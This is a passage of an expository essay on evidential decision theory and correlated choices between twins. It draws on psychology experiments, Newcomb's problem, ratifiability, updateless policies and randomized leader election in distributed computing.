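The wide view is best supported by cases like the schoolchildren's long division. Its defenders can say that a player's upbringing and temperament, like the colour of her shoes, stop mattering once she attends to the argument. The narrower view is more plausible where the argument is disputed, because a person's choice then depends on which considerations occur to her first, how much weight she gives them and when she stops thinking. Even two clever people who have read the same books may differ on these points.

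Defining the class by the rule its members follow raises another problem. Suppose "superrational" means "cooperates in such games for Hofstadter's reason". Superrational players then cooperate by definition, so a player's own choice is evidence about whether she is superrational, but not about how superrational players behave. A player who finds herself defecting learns only that she isn't superrational. If she knew that her partner was superrational in this sense, defecting would be the right choice even under EDT.

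To be useful, the similarity has to exist before the choice and not already reveal what the choice will be. Near copies easily meet this condition because they share a whole way of thinking, and neither knows yet what it will lead them to choose. A defender of the wide view could point to responsiveness to good arguments, which also exists before the choice. But she would have to show that the better argument determines what such people do, and that they don't know which argument is better before they decide.

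A player can act without settling the dispute. Suppose she thinks her partner may be a near copy, who is certain to match her choice, and is otherwise an ordinary member of a class in which she considers every split between the two choices equally likely. An ordinary member would match her with probability 2/3, just short of the required 5/7. A 1/7 chance that her partner is a near copy raises the overall probability of a match to 5/7. If she instead thinks that ordinary members choose independently of her and are equally likely to make either choice, she needs a 3/7 chance that he is a near copy.

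This affects the advice to defect when a is 1. A player may work through the sums in this section and defect because r is only 2/3, but her partner may have worked through them too. If he starts from the same beliefs and follows the same theory, he is closer to a copy of her than to a random draw, and r is higher than 2/3.

### Why two people may assign different correlations

The strength of the correlation between two players depends on who is judging it, as with the coin of unknown bias. A woman from a village where people nearly always act alike might play once against a man from a town where every question divides the residents. If experience leads her to set a at 1/2 and him to set it at 2, she puts the chance that they choose alike at 75 per cent and he puts it at 60. She therefore estimates the correlation at 0.5 and he estimates it at 0.2. By EDT she should cooperate and he should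 defect, though neither has made an error in reasoning.

One of their estimates can still be more accurate than the other. If they both played many partners and counted how often those partners matched them, one estimate would probably fit the record better. But there is no single correct estimate for the pair that is independent of what someone knows about it.

The correlation can be stronger in one direction even when both players have the same beliefs. The pair in the opening section judge arguments alike, but she cooperates only if the case for it is overwhelming, while he cooperates if it is at least good. Suppose both put her chance of cooperating at 10 per cent and his at 50 per cent. If she cooperates, he is certain to, and if she defects, his chance is 4/9, or about 44 per cent. If he cooperates, her chance is 20 per cent, and if he defects, it is zero. The correlation is therefore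 0.56 from her point of view and 0.2 from his. She can expect $3.00 from cooperating and $2.78 from defecting, while he can expect $0.60 from cooperating and $1.00 from defecting.

EDT again recommends that she cooperate and he defect, although this time they agree about every probability. They couldn't hold these beliefs if both knew that both followed EDT, because his probability of defecting would then be 1, not 1/2. Spohn's dependency equilibria rule out such combinations, because they require every act that a player might take to be the best one in her own judgment.

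### The false consensus effect

People tend to see their own choices as common. Ross, Greene and House (1977) named this tendency in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. In one of their studies, 320 Stanford undergraduates each read one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one story, a supermarket has secretly filmed a customer's praise and wants her permission to use it in a commercial. Students who said they would sign the release thought that 76 per cent of their peers would sign too, while those who said they would refuse thought that 57 per cent would sign.

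Ross and colleagues tested a real decision by asking 80 other students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large sign that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The 48 who agreed estimated, on average, that 62 per cent of students would agree, while the 32 who refused estimated 33 per cent, so both groups believed they were in the majority.

Students who would wear a sign and students who wouldn't gave different estimates of how many others would. Ross and colleagues took this for a bias. The estimates couldn't both be right, so early researchers concluded that somebody was reasoning badly. But the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989, as Krueger and Clement report, that a person's own choice is a sample of one and that people are right to learn from it. Someone who draws a blue chip should expect more blue chips than someone who draws a red one, and at least one of them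 will be mistaken even though both reasoned well.

Dawes's rule gives roughly the gap found in the sandwich-board study. If every share is equally likely beforehand, those who agree should estimate that 67 per cent of people would agree, and those who refuse should estimate 33 per cent, a gap of 33 points. The average gap in the study was 29 points, but it was about 18 for "Eat at Joe's" and 40 for "Repent", so some of the close fit comes from averaging.

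Krueger and Clement tested whether people were reasoning as Dawes proposed. They asked 122 students at Brown University whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality inventory, and then what percentage of adults would agree. For all 40 statements, students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than students who didn't. Some students had read a warning about this bias, some saw the true percentage after each guess, and some had both, but none of this made a reliable difference.

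A further experiment, with 319 students, compared estimates about people with estimates about chips in an urn. In one group, 222 students read about the sandwich-board request and estimated how many students had agreed. They then supposedly learned that one student they happened to meet had agreed, then three, then twenty. The other 97 made the same series of estimates about blue chips. After a single blue chip, three quarters of the urn group still guessed 50 per cent, where Dawes's rule gives 67. Hearing about one student who agreed didn't shift the average estimate of compliance either. Yet students who would have worn the sign themselves started out about 20 points above those who would not. After hearing of twenty students who had all agreed, the two groups were still 15 points apart, though by Dawes's rule their own choice, as one more observation, should by then have made a difference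 of less than 5 points.

So people act as if their own choice is strong evidence about others and an identical choice by someone else is almost no evidence, though statistically the two should count equally. Krueger and Clement suspected that people generally learn too little from a small sample but make an exception for their own choice, and that these two errors cancel out. Dawes may therefore be right that people's beliefs are reasonable when they have only their own choice to go on, but wrong if he supposed that they reach those beliefs by reasoning about samples.

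The experiments measure beliefs, and only indirectly. EDT requires one person's estimates, made before she chooses, of how others will choose given each choice she could make. Ross and colleagues compared estimates from different people, who may have disagreed about their fellow students before they heard about the sign. Players who cooperate in prisoner's dilemma experiments also tend to expect more cooperation than players who defect, but some may cooperate because they already expect it. Even if a player held the average beliefs from the sandwich-board study about her partner's cooperation, she would expect $2.32 from defecting and $1.87 from cooperating, so under EDT she should defect.

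### Voting and the voter's illusion

People might vote partly because they believe their own choice reveals something about how others will choose. A single vote almost never decides an election, but when someone gives this as a reason not to vote, many people reply that democracy would collapse if everyone thought that way. *Humans do acausal coordination all the time* interprets this reply as an appeal to correlation. A voter resembles others who share her views, so if she decides that voting is worthwhile, many of them will probably decide the same, and their votes together may matter. The essay applies similar reasoning to recycling and to dieting, where the like-minded others are the dieter's future selves.

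The argument works only if a voter's choice is stronger evidence about her own side's turnout than about the other side's. Suppose each side has a million supporters, and a woman's decision to vote raises her estimate of her own side's turnout by a tenth of a percentage point, or a thousand votes. If she decided to vote out of civic duty or because the weather was good, her decision may be just as much evidence about turnout on the other side, and then her party's expected lead doesn't change. She gains only if her decision reflects something particular to her own side, such as enthusiasm for its candidate.

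The essay notes that hardly anyone pays extra tax voluntarily, although the argument "if everyone did it" applies there too. Its explanation is that almost nobody pays extra, so one person's choice to do so isn't linked to many others paying. In the population model, someone deciding whether to pay extra already knows that the share who do is close to zero, so by paying she would mainly learn that she is unusual.

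Several readers thought the account too generous. One held that people vote out of habit and loyalty, and that "what if everyone did that?" is a rationalization. In his view, people vote but don't pay extra tax because voting is normal and paying extra tax isn't. Another reader argued that voting has an ordinary causal effect, since published turnout figures show future voters how seriously their fellow citizens take elections. The author replied that one vote barely changes those figures, and that nobody publishes figures on how much the neighbours recycle. Everyday behaviour can't show which explanation is right, because people who vote usually have several reasons at once.

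Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tried to separate the causal effect of a vote from what it indicates about other people's votes. They gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory. Only one theory made a student's vote a sign of the result, by letting her imagine that she could induce like-minded people to vote by voting herself. A single vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but more students said they would vote after reading the theory that made their vote a sign of the result.

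The students reported only their intentions, and the word "induce" suggests causing other people to vote. Students who thought they would do that were under an illusion, the "voter's illusion" of the paper's subtitle. Those who merely took their decision as a clue to what others would do were reasoning as EDT recommends. Both groups would have given the same answer, so the experiment can't tell them apart.

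In a companion experiment that observed behaviour, Quattrone and Tversky had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water, exercise, and then hold it in the water again. Some had been told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others that they tolerate it worse. On the second attempt, the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told went with a long life. Keeping an arm in cold water doesn't lengthen life, so the students appear to have been producing evidence that they would live long, much like a smoker who quits because smoking is evidence of a gene. This may have required self-deception, which the paper's subtitle mentions, because a student who admitted that she was holding out to get good news would have had less reason to believe it.

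### Acting on a supposed prediction

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) paid people to play a small version of Newcomb's problem. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take it alone, and nothing if the system had predicted that she would take both. Participants knew that the contents were already fixed. The researchers said nothing about how accurate the AI was, and it made no real predictions. In the first study, they programmed it to "predict" that everyone would take Box B alone, so participants who did so earned $3 instead of the $4 they would have earned by taking both.

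In that study of 200 participants, 41 per cent left the dollar behind when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel had filled the box. In the next study, of 601 participants, the figures were 45 per cent for the AI and 15 per cent for a random generator. Talking with a chatbot posing as the predictor made no difference, with 42 per cent leaving the dollar. Some people evidently leave the dollar even when they gain nothing by it, so only the difference between the AI and random conditions, 15 to 30 percentage points, can reflect the supposed prediction.

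The participants' beliefs are harder to reconcile with EDT. If the AI is right with probability p whichever option a person takes, one box is worth 3p dollars and both are worth 4 − 3p, so EDT favours one box only if p exceeds two thirds. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average. At that figure, one box is worth $1.86 and both are worth $2.14. Those who took one box and those who took both gave similar estimates. Naito and Shirado conclude that belief in the AI's accuracy doesn't explain the choice by itself, and that people differed in whether they treated their own act as linked to the prediction. Philosophers divide over Newcomb's problem in the same way.

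The effect also appears when the predictor is human. In a third study, 303 people read stories with the same structure. In one, a company has already decided whether to hire an applicant, based on a prediction of whether she will go to interviews elsewhere, and she must now accept or decline another interview. Across the stories, 27 per cent of people gave up the sure benefit when an AI had made the prediction, 37 per cent when a human expert had, and 11 per cent when there was no prediction.

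In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the results. When the AI always "predicted" that they would take both boxes, people who took only Box B got nothing each time. The share taking only Box B fell over the rounds but was still 31 per cent in the fifth, twice the rate with the random generator in the earlier study. The comparison is rough because the earlier participants were different people who had played only once. Even so, it is hard to describe people as following the evidence if they keep taking an empty box after seeing the predictor fail.

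A prisoner's dilemma allows a more direct comparison, because an experimenter can tell a player what her opponent has done. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported that many people defected when they knew their opponent's choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, by which a person who would choose the same act whether or not an event has happened should also choose it without knowing. Shafir and Tversky concluded that people often fail to think through each possibility under uncertainty.

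A follower of EDT could behave this way without losing track of the possibilities. While she doesn't know her opponent's move, her own choice is evidence about it, so she may cooperate. Once she knows the move, her choice is no longer evidence about it, and she defects to take the extra dollar or two. The sure-thing principle is safe only when the act has no bearing on how likely the event is, and she thinks her choice does bear on how likely her opponent is to cooperate. The experiment shows that many people's cooperation depends on not knowing the other player's move, but it doesn't show whether they had lost track of the possibilities or were treating their own choice as a sign of the other player's.

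## How knowledge weakens the correlation

A person's choice can give her evidence about something only if she doesn't already know it. Someone who knows a coin's bias, for example, learns nothing about the second toss from the first. Her knowledge screens off one toss from the other. In general, a known fact T screens off an act A from a state S when the act gives no further evidence about the state once T is known, so that P(S | A and T) = P(S | T). A player in the twin prisoner's dilemma may know such a fact about herself or about other players. If it screens off her act from her twin's, EDT recommends defecting, as CDT does.

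### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells used screening off to defend EDT in the case of a smoker who believes a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Her chance of cancer is 80 per cent if she smokes and 20 per cent if she doesn't. These chances would result, for example, if half of all people carried the gene, including seven in eight smokers and one in eight non-smokers, and if 90 per cent of carriers and 10 per cent of everyone else got cancer.

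Now suppose the gene leads people to smoke only by giving them a craving, which every carrier feels and nobody else does. A woman who notices the craving can infer that she carries the gene, so her chance of cancer is 90 per cent whether she smokes or not. With smoking worth 1 to her and cancer −10, she expects −8 if she smokes and −9 if she abstains. A woman without the craving expects 0 if she smokes and −1 if she abstains. Under EDT, both women should therefore smoke.

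The craving doesn't have to be a perfect sign of the gene. Suppose nine in ten carriers feel it, as do one in ten non-carriers. A woman with the craving then puts her chance of cancer at 82 per cent, and smoking doesn't change that figure as long as the gene influences smoking only through the craving. If the gene also weakened people's resolve in a way they couldn't notice, giving in to the craving would be further evidence of the gene, so smoking would again raise her estimate.

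Philosophers call a sign of this kind a tickle. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) imagines a literal tickle in the little finger, which a player in Newcomb's problem feels only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Eells argued that a sophisticated agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires can always substitute for such a tickle, and he called this knowledge a metatickle. He reasoned that a common cause can lead a rational person to act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. Once she knows what she believes and wants, she can learn nothing more about the cause from her act.

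Knowing which decision theory one follows can also weaken the correlation. An example on LessWrong, a community site that discusses decision theory, involves a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Of those who pet a cat when they get the chance, 20 per cent have the parasite, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. EDT seems to advise against petting even a perfectly clean cat, because petting is evidence of having the parasite. But if everyone who followed EDT refused for this reason, a person who knew she followed EDT would learn nothing about whether she had the parasite by refusing.

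Lewis granted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also advise people who aren't fully rational in this sense. They may act on influences other than their beliefs and desires, or be unable to tell how strong their beliefs and desires are before they act. Huttegger answers that CDT is demanding too, since its followers have to work out what causes what. That is a fair reply when comparing the two theories at their best, but it doesn't help a smoker who can't tell a craving from boredom.

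*Egan and Agents* offers a remedy that doesn't rely on introspection. In its example, which comes from the philosopher Huw Price, a man who loves chocolate knows that a bodily state causes both migraines and a tendency to eat chocolate. Since his decision can't affect that state, he should treat the state as equally likely whether or not he eats chocolate, and so he should eat it. But a player's decision can't affect her twin's choice either. If she treated that choice the same way, she would defect, so someone who thinks the twins' case differs from the smoker's would need a reason to limit the remedy.

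### When twins share the deliberation itself

A smoker can notice her craving before she has decided anything. The twins also know beforehand what they believe, what they want and how they reason, but neither knows where the reasoning will lead. They are like the schoolgirl who knows that she and the boy are doing the same long division. That knowledge doesn't screen off her answer from his until she has worked it out. Similarly, a twin's knowledge of her initial beliefs and desires leaves her choice as informative about the other twin's as it was before.

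The philosopher Richard Jeffrey placed the metatickle at the end of deliberation. He argued that once a prisoner has made up her mind, but before she acts, she knows nearly as much about the choice of the other prisoner, her twin, as she will after acting. If she has decided to cooperate, she is already almost sure that her twin will too, so she can defect and still expect the twin to cooperate.

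This argument depends on how she would explain a sudden defection. It could come from an unexpected last step in the shared reasoning, in which case the twin also defects, or from something that affected only her, such as a slip of the hand, in which case the twin still cooperates. Let s be her probability that a last-minute defection would be hers alone. Defecting then has an expected value of 5s + (1 − s), or 1 + 4s, dollars, while cooperating is worth about $3, so defecting is better only if s is above one half. She can be sure that she will cooperate without knowing s, which could be close to zero for an exact copy in an identical room.

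### Ratifiability

Jeffrey turned his idea into a test. An act is ratifiable if an agent who had finally decided on it, but hadn't yet performed it, would find its expected utility at least as high as that of any alternative. The test requires the agent to imagine deciding on one act and performing another.

Suppose a player thinks her twin is 90 per cent likely to do whatever she decides to do, and that whether she carries out her decision is no further evidence of the twin's choice. If she has decided to cooperate, she expects $2.70 from cooperating and $4.60 from defecting, so cooperation is not ratifiable. If she has decided to defect, she expects $1.40 from defecting and $0.30 from cooperating, so defection is ratifiable. An EDT agent who accepts only ratifiable acts therefore defects.

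The result reverses if the twins' slips are as closely matched as their decisions. A player who decided to cooperate but slipped and defected would then expect her twin to have done the same, so she would expect $1 instead of $3, and cooperation would be ratifiable. Defection would not be, because a player who decided to defect would expect $3 instead of $1 if she slipped and cooperated. So the test favours defection in the twin case only on the disputed assumption that a player's decision screens off her act, meaning that once her decision is known, her act gives no further evidence about what her twin does.

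The test also leaves some agents with no permissible option. Suppose a reliable predictor puts $100 in whichever of two boxes it expects a player not to choose. Once she decides on either box, the other looks better, so neither choice is ratifiable. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) reject ratifiability requirements mainly because they can forbid every act.

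### Deliberation that gets stuck

The philosopher Brian Skyrms doubted that deliberation always reaches the certainty that Jeffrey assumed. In his model, an agent gradually becomes more inclined towards whichever act currently looks better. The evidential correlation is strongest while she is undecided, and it shrinks to zero as she becomes sure of what she will do. Skyrms applied the model to Newcomb's problem, but it works much the same way for twins.

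Let x be a player's probability that she will cooperate. Suppose that her twin cooperates with the same probability and that the correlation between their choices is 4x(1 − x), which is 1 when x is one half and 0 when x is 0 or 1. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating looks better when x is between about 0.10 and 0.86. A player who starts out undecided therefore leans further towards cooperating until x reaches about 0.86, where both acts have an expected payoff of about $2.78. If x rises above that, the correlation becomes too weak, defecting looks better, and she drifts back. She ends up certain of defecting only if x starts below about 0.10.

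Huttegger replies that the agent has no reason to stop deliberating just because the two acts look equally good. As long as her act and the other state are correlated, she may have more to learn about her own inclinations. In his model of Newcomb's problem, the correlation fades as she deliberates, whether or not she is becoming sure of her act. She may lean towards taking one box at first, but she always ends up taking both.

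Huttegger limits this conclusion to agents who act with what he calls integrity, meaning that only their beliefs, values and the decision rule they endorse determine what they do. If an agent suspects that a hidden factor also influences her, and that the predictor knows about it, some of the correlation can survive. Twins might share such a factor, for example an unconscious dislike of betraying people. Exact twins pose a further problem even if they act with integrity. Huttegger assumes that self-knowledge makes the correlation fade, but a twin may know herself perfectly and still believe that if she defected, her twin would be defecting too.

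### Whether the act is already determined

Nozick discussed an argument for taking both boxes based on what a better-informed player would do. A player who knew what was in the opaque box would take both boxes, whether it was full or empty, so she should also take both without knowing. In the twin case, a player who knew her twin's move would defect whichever it was, so by the same reasoning she should defect without knowing it.

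In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment accepts that people should defer to better-informed versions of themselves, but he thinks this can favour EDT. A version of the player who knew every fact that her decision doesn't affect would know the past, the laws of nature and her twin's choice. If these facts determine that she will cooperate, this version of her knows that defecting is impossible and can't put a value on it. Kment concludes that each act should be judged on the assumption that it is compatible with the facts the agent can't influence. If perfect twins' acts are determined in advance, cooperating is compatible with those facts only when the twin cooperates too. Cooperating is therefore worth $3, and defecting is worth $1.

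On Kment's view, an agent should follow EDT if she is certain that facts outside her influence determine her act, and CDT if she is certain that they don't. If she is unsure, she should take a weighted average of the two. Suppose a player thinks that each twin is equally likely to cooperate or defect, whether or not their acts are determined, and that the acts are certain to match if they are determined. She should cooperate only if she is more than 60 per cent confident that they are determined. At exactly 60 per cent, cooperating and defecting are each worth about $2.14.

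Kment supports his view with a bet that the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised. A person who is certain of determinism can raise her arm or keep it down. If the past and the laws of nature guarantee that she won't raise it, she wins $10 by raising it and $1 by keeping it down. If they don't, she loses $1 by raising it and $10 by keeping it down. She does better by raising it in either case, so standard versions of CDT recommend that. But she can be sure that anyone who raises her arm loses $1 and anyone who keeps it down wins $1.

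The main drawback of Kment's account is that a tiny change in how certain the player thinks her choice is can reverse which option is worth more. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99 per cent reliable and the player thinks the opaque box equally likely to be full or empty. If she thinks the past makes her choice 99.99 per cent certain, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If she thinks the past makes it fully certain, the values become $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the change is reasonable, because an act that was very unlikely has become impossible in some of the cases the player considers. Still, she would have to base her decision on a difference of one in ten thousand that she has no practical way of detecting.

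### Seeing what others do

Knowledge of other people's choices weakens the correlation in a simpler way. Under EDT, a player in the beta model with a = 1/2 should cooperate as long as she has seen nobody else choose. Suppose she then watches seven other members of her reference class choose, and two of them cooperate. If she now cooperates, three of the eight choices will be cooperative, and the chance that her partner cooperates is 3.5/9, or 39 per cent. If she defects, it is 2.5/9, or 28 per cent. Her own choice now changes that chance by only 1/9, down from 1/2.

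In this model the correlation after n observations is 1/(2a + 1 + n). It depends on how many people she has watched but not on what they did, while her expected payoffs depend on both.

| What she has seen (a = 1/2) | Chance that partner cooperates if she does | Chance if she defects | Evidential correlation | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | $2.25 | $2.00 |
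| One cooperator | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.33 | $2.50 | $3.00 |
| One defector | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | $1.50 | $1.67 |
| Two cooperators and five defectors | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.11 | $1.17 | $2.11 |

A single observation is enough to change EDT's advice, whichever way the observed person chose. If a player expects near unanimity, with a at 0.1, EDT instead recommends doing the opposite of what she sees. If she sees one person cooperate, she can expect $3.00 from defecting and $2.86 from cooperating. If she sees one person defect, she can expect $1.50 from cooperating and $1.18 from defecting. After two observations the correlation is below 1/3 whatever a is, so EDT always recommends defecting in Hofstadter's game.

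With other payoffs, the correlation can matter for much longer. In Lewis's version, where each player can give up a thousand dollars to send the other a million, someone with a = 1/2 would have to watch 998 people choose before EDT stopped favouring the gift.

These figures assume that her partner is an ordinary member of the class. If her partner is a near copy who has watched the same seven people, what she saw may change what they both do, but it gives her no reason to expect their choices to differ. For most encounters, though, the model supports Oesterheld's argument about superrationality. He argues that people usually have other evidence about how those around them think and behave, so their own choices add little evidence. He therefore expects superrationality to matter mainly among agents who can't observe one another.

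### Paying not to know

Once a player has seen her twin's move, the correlation is gone and under EDT she should defect. She may foresee this and prefer not to look, which is odd, since free information normally can't hurt someone who can ignore it.

Suppose the player with a = 1/2 can watch one other person before she plays. If she doesn't watch, she will cooperate and can expect $2.25. If she does, she will defect whatever she sees. The value of watching depends on what her decision to watch indicates about her partner. If that decision is as strong a sign of a defecting class as defecting without watching would be, she can expect $2.00 from watching and should pay up to 25 cents to avoid it. If the decision indicates nothing about her partner, he is as likely to cooperate as not, and she can expect $3.00 from watching and defecting.

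Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the player pays them $1. A follower of EDT who saw the contents would take both boxes. The predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so she would get $1,000. If she pays to stay ignorant, she will take only the opaque box and will probably find $1 million in it. Under EDT, she should therefore pay. Isaacs and Levinstein don't consider this especially damaging to EDT, because she is paying to prevent a later choice that she already disapproves of.

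They think another case is much worse. Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to torture a man called John. They show him a light twice and erase his memory in between. If he is safe, the light is green 90 per cent of the time, and if he is to be tortured, it is red 90 per cent of the time. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. John knows that he will always make the same choice when he sees red.

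John sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should put his chance of torture at 90 per cent. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second light, and it may be red only because he paid to rig it. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that his chance of torture is then about 86.7 per cent. Their calculation uses lights of varying brightness, to avoid a dispute about what people can infer when they don't know the time. John cares far more about torture than about a dollar, so under EDT he should pay, even though those who pay are tortured just as often as those who don't.

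Lewis accused EDT of recommending an ostrich's policy of managing the news instead of the facts. Isaacs and Levinstein think this case proves him right. They argue that the tickle defence can't help here, because John learns from what he does, not from any inclination to do it. They grant that a ratifiability requirement would probably change the verdict. The case can also be told without memory loss, using twins who are certain to choose alike.

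A follower of FDT can cooperate with her twin without accepting that John should pay, because the coin doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning. Someone who defends cooperation using EDT alone can't draw this distinction, since good news about a twin and about a coin count in the same way under EDT.

### Evidence about how alike two agents are

A player can learn how similar her partner is to her without learning what he will do. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that EDT agents often have reason to seek such evidence. He assumes that two agents' choices correlate only because they may be following similar procedures, and that neither agent can affect what the other believes about her except through the correlation with a single choice. The second assumption excludes predictors and cases where one agent sees what the other has chosen.

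In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. Sending the money is worthwhile for Alice only if the evidential correlation between their choices is above 1/3. For a small fee, each can first press a button that reveals whether the correlation is 0.5 or 0.1. If both values are equally likely, sending the money without pressing has an expected value of −$0.10 for Alice, so she would rather do nothing. If she presses and sends the money only when the correlation is 0.5, she can expect to gain $0.25 before the fee, so she should press if the fee is lower than that. The same is true for Bob.

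Knowledge of this kind doesn't weaken the correlation on average. The correlation is 0.3 before anyone presses the button, and afterwards it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. In the beta model, by contrast, watching other members of a class lowers the correlation whatever the player sees. Alice also shouldn't count her own choice as evidence when she estimates how much Bob's choice reveals about hers. If she did, her choice would have probability 1 whatever Bob did, and the correlation would always come out as zero.

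The results are less intuitive when the correlations run in only one direction. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Carol's, and Carol's is evidence about Alice's, each with a correlation of 0.5. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. If Alice sends money to Bob, that suggests Bob will send money to Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If she sends it to Carol, that suggests Bob will send money to Alice, and she gains 50 cents on average. So Alice should help the person whose choice is evidence about hers. Finnveden argues that she should also pay to find out how strong that evidence is, rather than how strong the evidence from her own choice is about Bob's. He calls this conclusion "quite wild" and says it still puzzles him.

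### Keeping to an earlier policy

An agent who settles her policy before she looks can still cooperate afterward. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two twins moves first, and the second twin sees the first one's move. If both twins follow ordinary EDT and know this about each other, the second will defect whatever she sees. The first therefore gains nothing by cooperating, so both defect and get $1 each.

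Before the coin toss, they can see that a different policy would be better for both of them. If each cooperates when she moves first and copies the other's move when she moves second, they get $3 each. If the second mover defects instead, she gets $5 and the other gets nothing, for an average of $2.50. Updateless agents follow the copying policy even after the coin has landed, and so do agents who bound themselves to it before the toss, whatever decision theory they follow afterwards.

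Oesterheld favours making decisions updateless in this way. Under cohesive decision theory, a related proposal, people should do whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to do at the beginning of their lives. Someone who follows it in Newcomb's problem doesn't need to pay the experimenters to keep the opaque box closed, because she will take only that box whatever she sees inside.

An agent who chooses updatelessly sometimes gives up money she knows she could have. A twin who moves second and sees that the other has cooperated gives up a certain $2 by cooperating too. A player in Newcomb's problem who can see the million leaves the thousand dollars behind, even though taking it would not affect the million. If the predictor has made a mistake and she sees an empty box instead, she still leaves the thousand and goes home with nothing. Defenders of updateless choice reply that people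 willing to accept these losses rarely face an empty box or a defecting twin, but this does not reduce the loss for someone who does.

An updateless agent also relies on her earlier beliefs, which may have been wrong. Suppose the player with a = 1/2 had committed to cooperating whatever she saw. After watching five of seven people defect, she would expect to lose 94 cents by keeping that commitment. She could have chosen a policy that allowed for such evidence, but then she would have had to decide in advance which observations should count and how much knowledge to set aside. Finnveden imagines two agents who each have an even chance of gaining power, and who would both benefit if whoever gained it helped the other. Once they know who has the power, the powerful one has nothing to gain by helping. An updateless agent helps anyway, because helping was the better policy when she didn't know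 who would gain power.

Finnveden also argues that an ordinary EDT agent wouldn't choose to become fully updateless. Suppose Alice and Bob each appoint an agent to play for them, and each agent can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can appoint an updateless agent or one that always defects. She thinks Bob is equally likely to appoint either kind, and that two updateless agents would almost certainly act alike. An updateless agent would therefore pay the dollar, because paying makes it more likely that Bob's agent pays too. But if Alice's choice of agent gives her no evidence about what Bob or his agent will do, she saves a dollar by appointing the defector. In Finnveden's view, she wants her agent to cooperate with those whose choices correlated with hers when she appointed it, regardless of any new correlations the agent has. He adds that appointing an updateless agent would be much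 better if each side could see which agent the other had appointed.

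## Randomizing to act differently under the same policy

More knowledge weakens a correlation by giving a player evidence about the other players beyond her own choice. Randomizing can remove the correlation even between perfect copies who know the same things. In the prisoner's dilemma, twins who toss separate coins earn less than they would if both cooperated. In some other games, players can win only if they act differently, and randomizing helps by giving copies a chance to do so.

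Hofstadter invented one such game, the Platonia dilemma. An Oklahoma oil trillionaire named S. N. Platonia writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to whoever sends him a telegram within 48 hours, but if two or more reply, nobody gets the money. The players don't know who the others are, Platonia will withdraw the offer if any of them tries to find out, and the winner must promise not to share.

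If all the players reach the same act by reasoning, either twenty telegrams arrive or none does, and nobody wins. Hofstadter's solution was for each player to roll a die and reply only if it comes up "good". Suppose each replies with probability p. The chance that a given player is the only one to reply is p(1 − p)¹⁹, so the chance that exactly one of the twenty replies is 20p(1 − p)¹⁹. The shared probability that maximizes this chance is 1/20, because the slope, 20(1 − p)¹⁸(1 − 20p), is positive when p is below 1/20 and negative when p is above it.

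| Shared probability of replying | Nobody replies | Exactly one replies | Two or more reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.8% | 16.5% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 26.4% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 27.0% | 60.8% |
| 50% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

With twenty-sided dice, each player has a 1.9 per cent chance of the billion, worth about $19 million on average. With more players and correspondingly larger dice, the chance that exactly one replies falls towards 1/e, or 36.8 per cent. *XKCD game theory question* (2024), a post on the blog The Universe of Discourse, notes that the same figure limits ALOHAnet, a network in which ground stations send data to one shared receiver without coordinating. Messages that arrive together garble each other, so at most 1/e of the capacity is usable.

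### Why identical machines cannot choose a leader

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they want identical machines to choose one among themselves as leader. This requires symmetry breaking, which means getting agents with the same rule and the same information to act differently. Unlike Platonia's players, the machines can exchange unlimited messages, but Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that messages alone don't solve the problem for nameless machines in a ring that all run the same deterministic program.

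The proof goes one round at a time. Suppose all the machines are in the same state when a round begins. Each sends the same message to its neighbour, so each receives the same message, and the program then puts them all in the same new state. Since the machines all start in the same state, they are in the same state after every round. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) compares this to raising a hand to claim the leadership, where as soon as one machine raises its hand, all the others do too.

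In *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, whose results first appeared in 1981, Itai and Rodeh gave each machine its own random number generator. In their simplest method, if *a* machines remain, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*, just as each of Platonia's players should reply with probability 1/20. Every candidate sends a token around the ring, so all the machines can count the candidates. A sole candidate becomes leader. If there are several, only they go on to the next phase, and if there are none, the same machines try again. In a large ring this takes about 2.44 phases on average. Platonia's players have only one phase, so they fail 62 per cent of the time.

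No random method can guarantee a leader by a fixed deadline. If one did, a programmer could write the same sequence of coin tosses into every machine and get a deterministic method, which Angluin proved impossible. The delay is usually short, though. Twins who toss coins until their results differ need two tosses each on average, and the chance that they are still tied after ten is 1 in 1,024.

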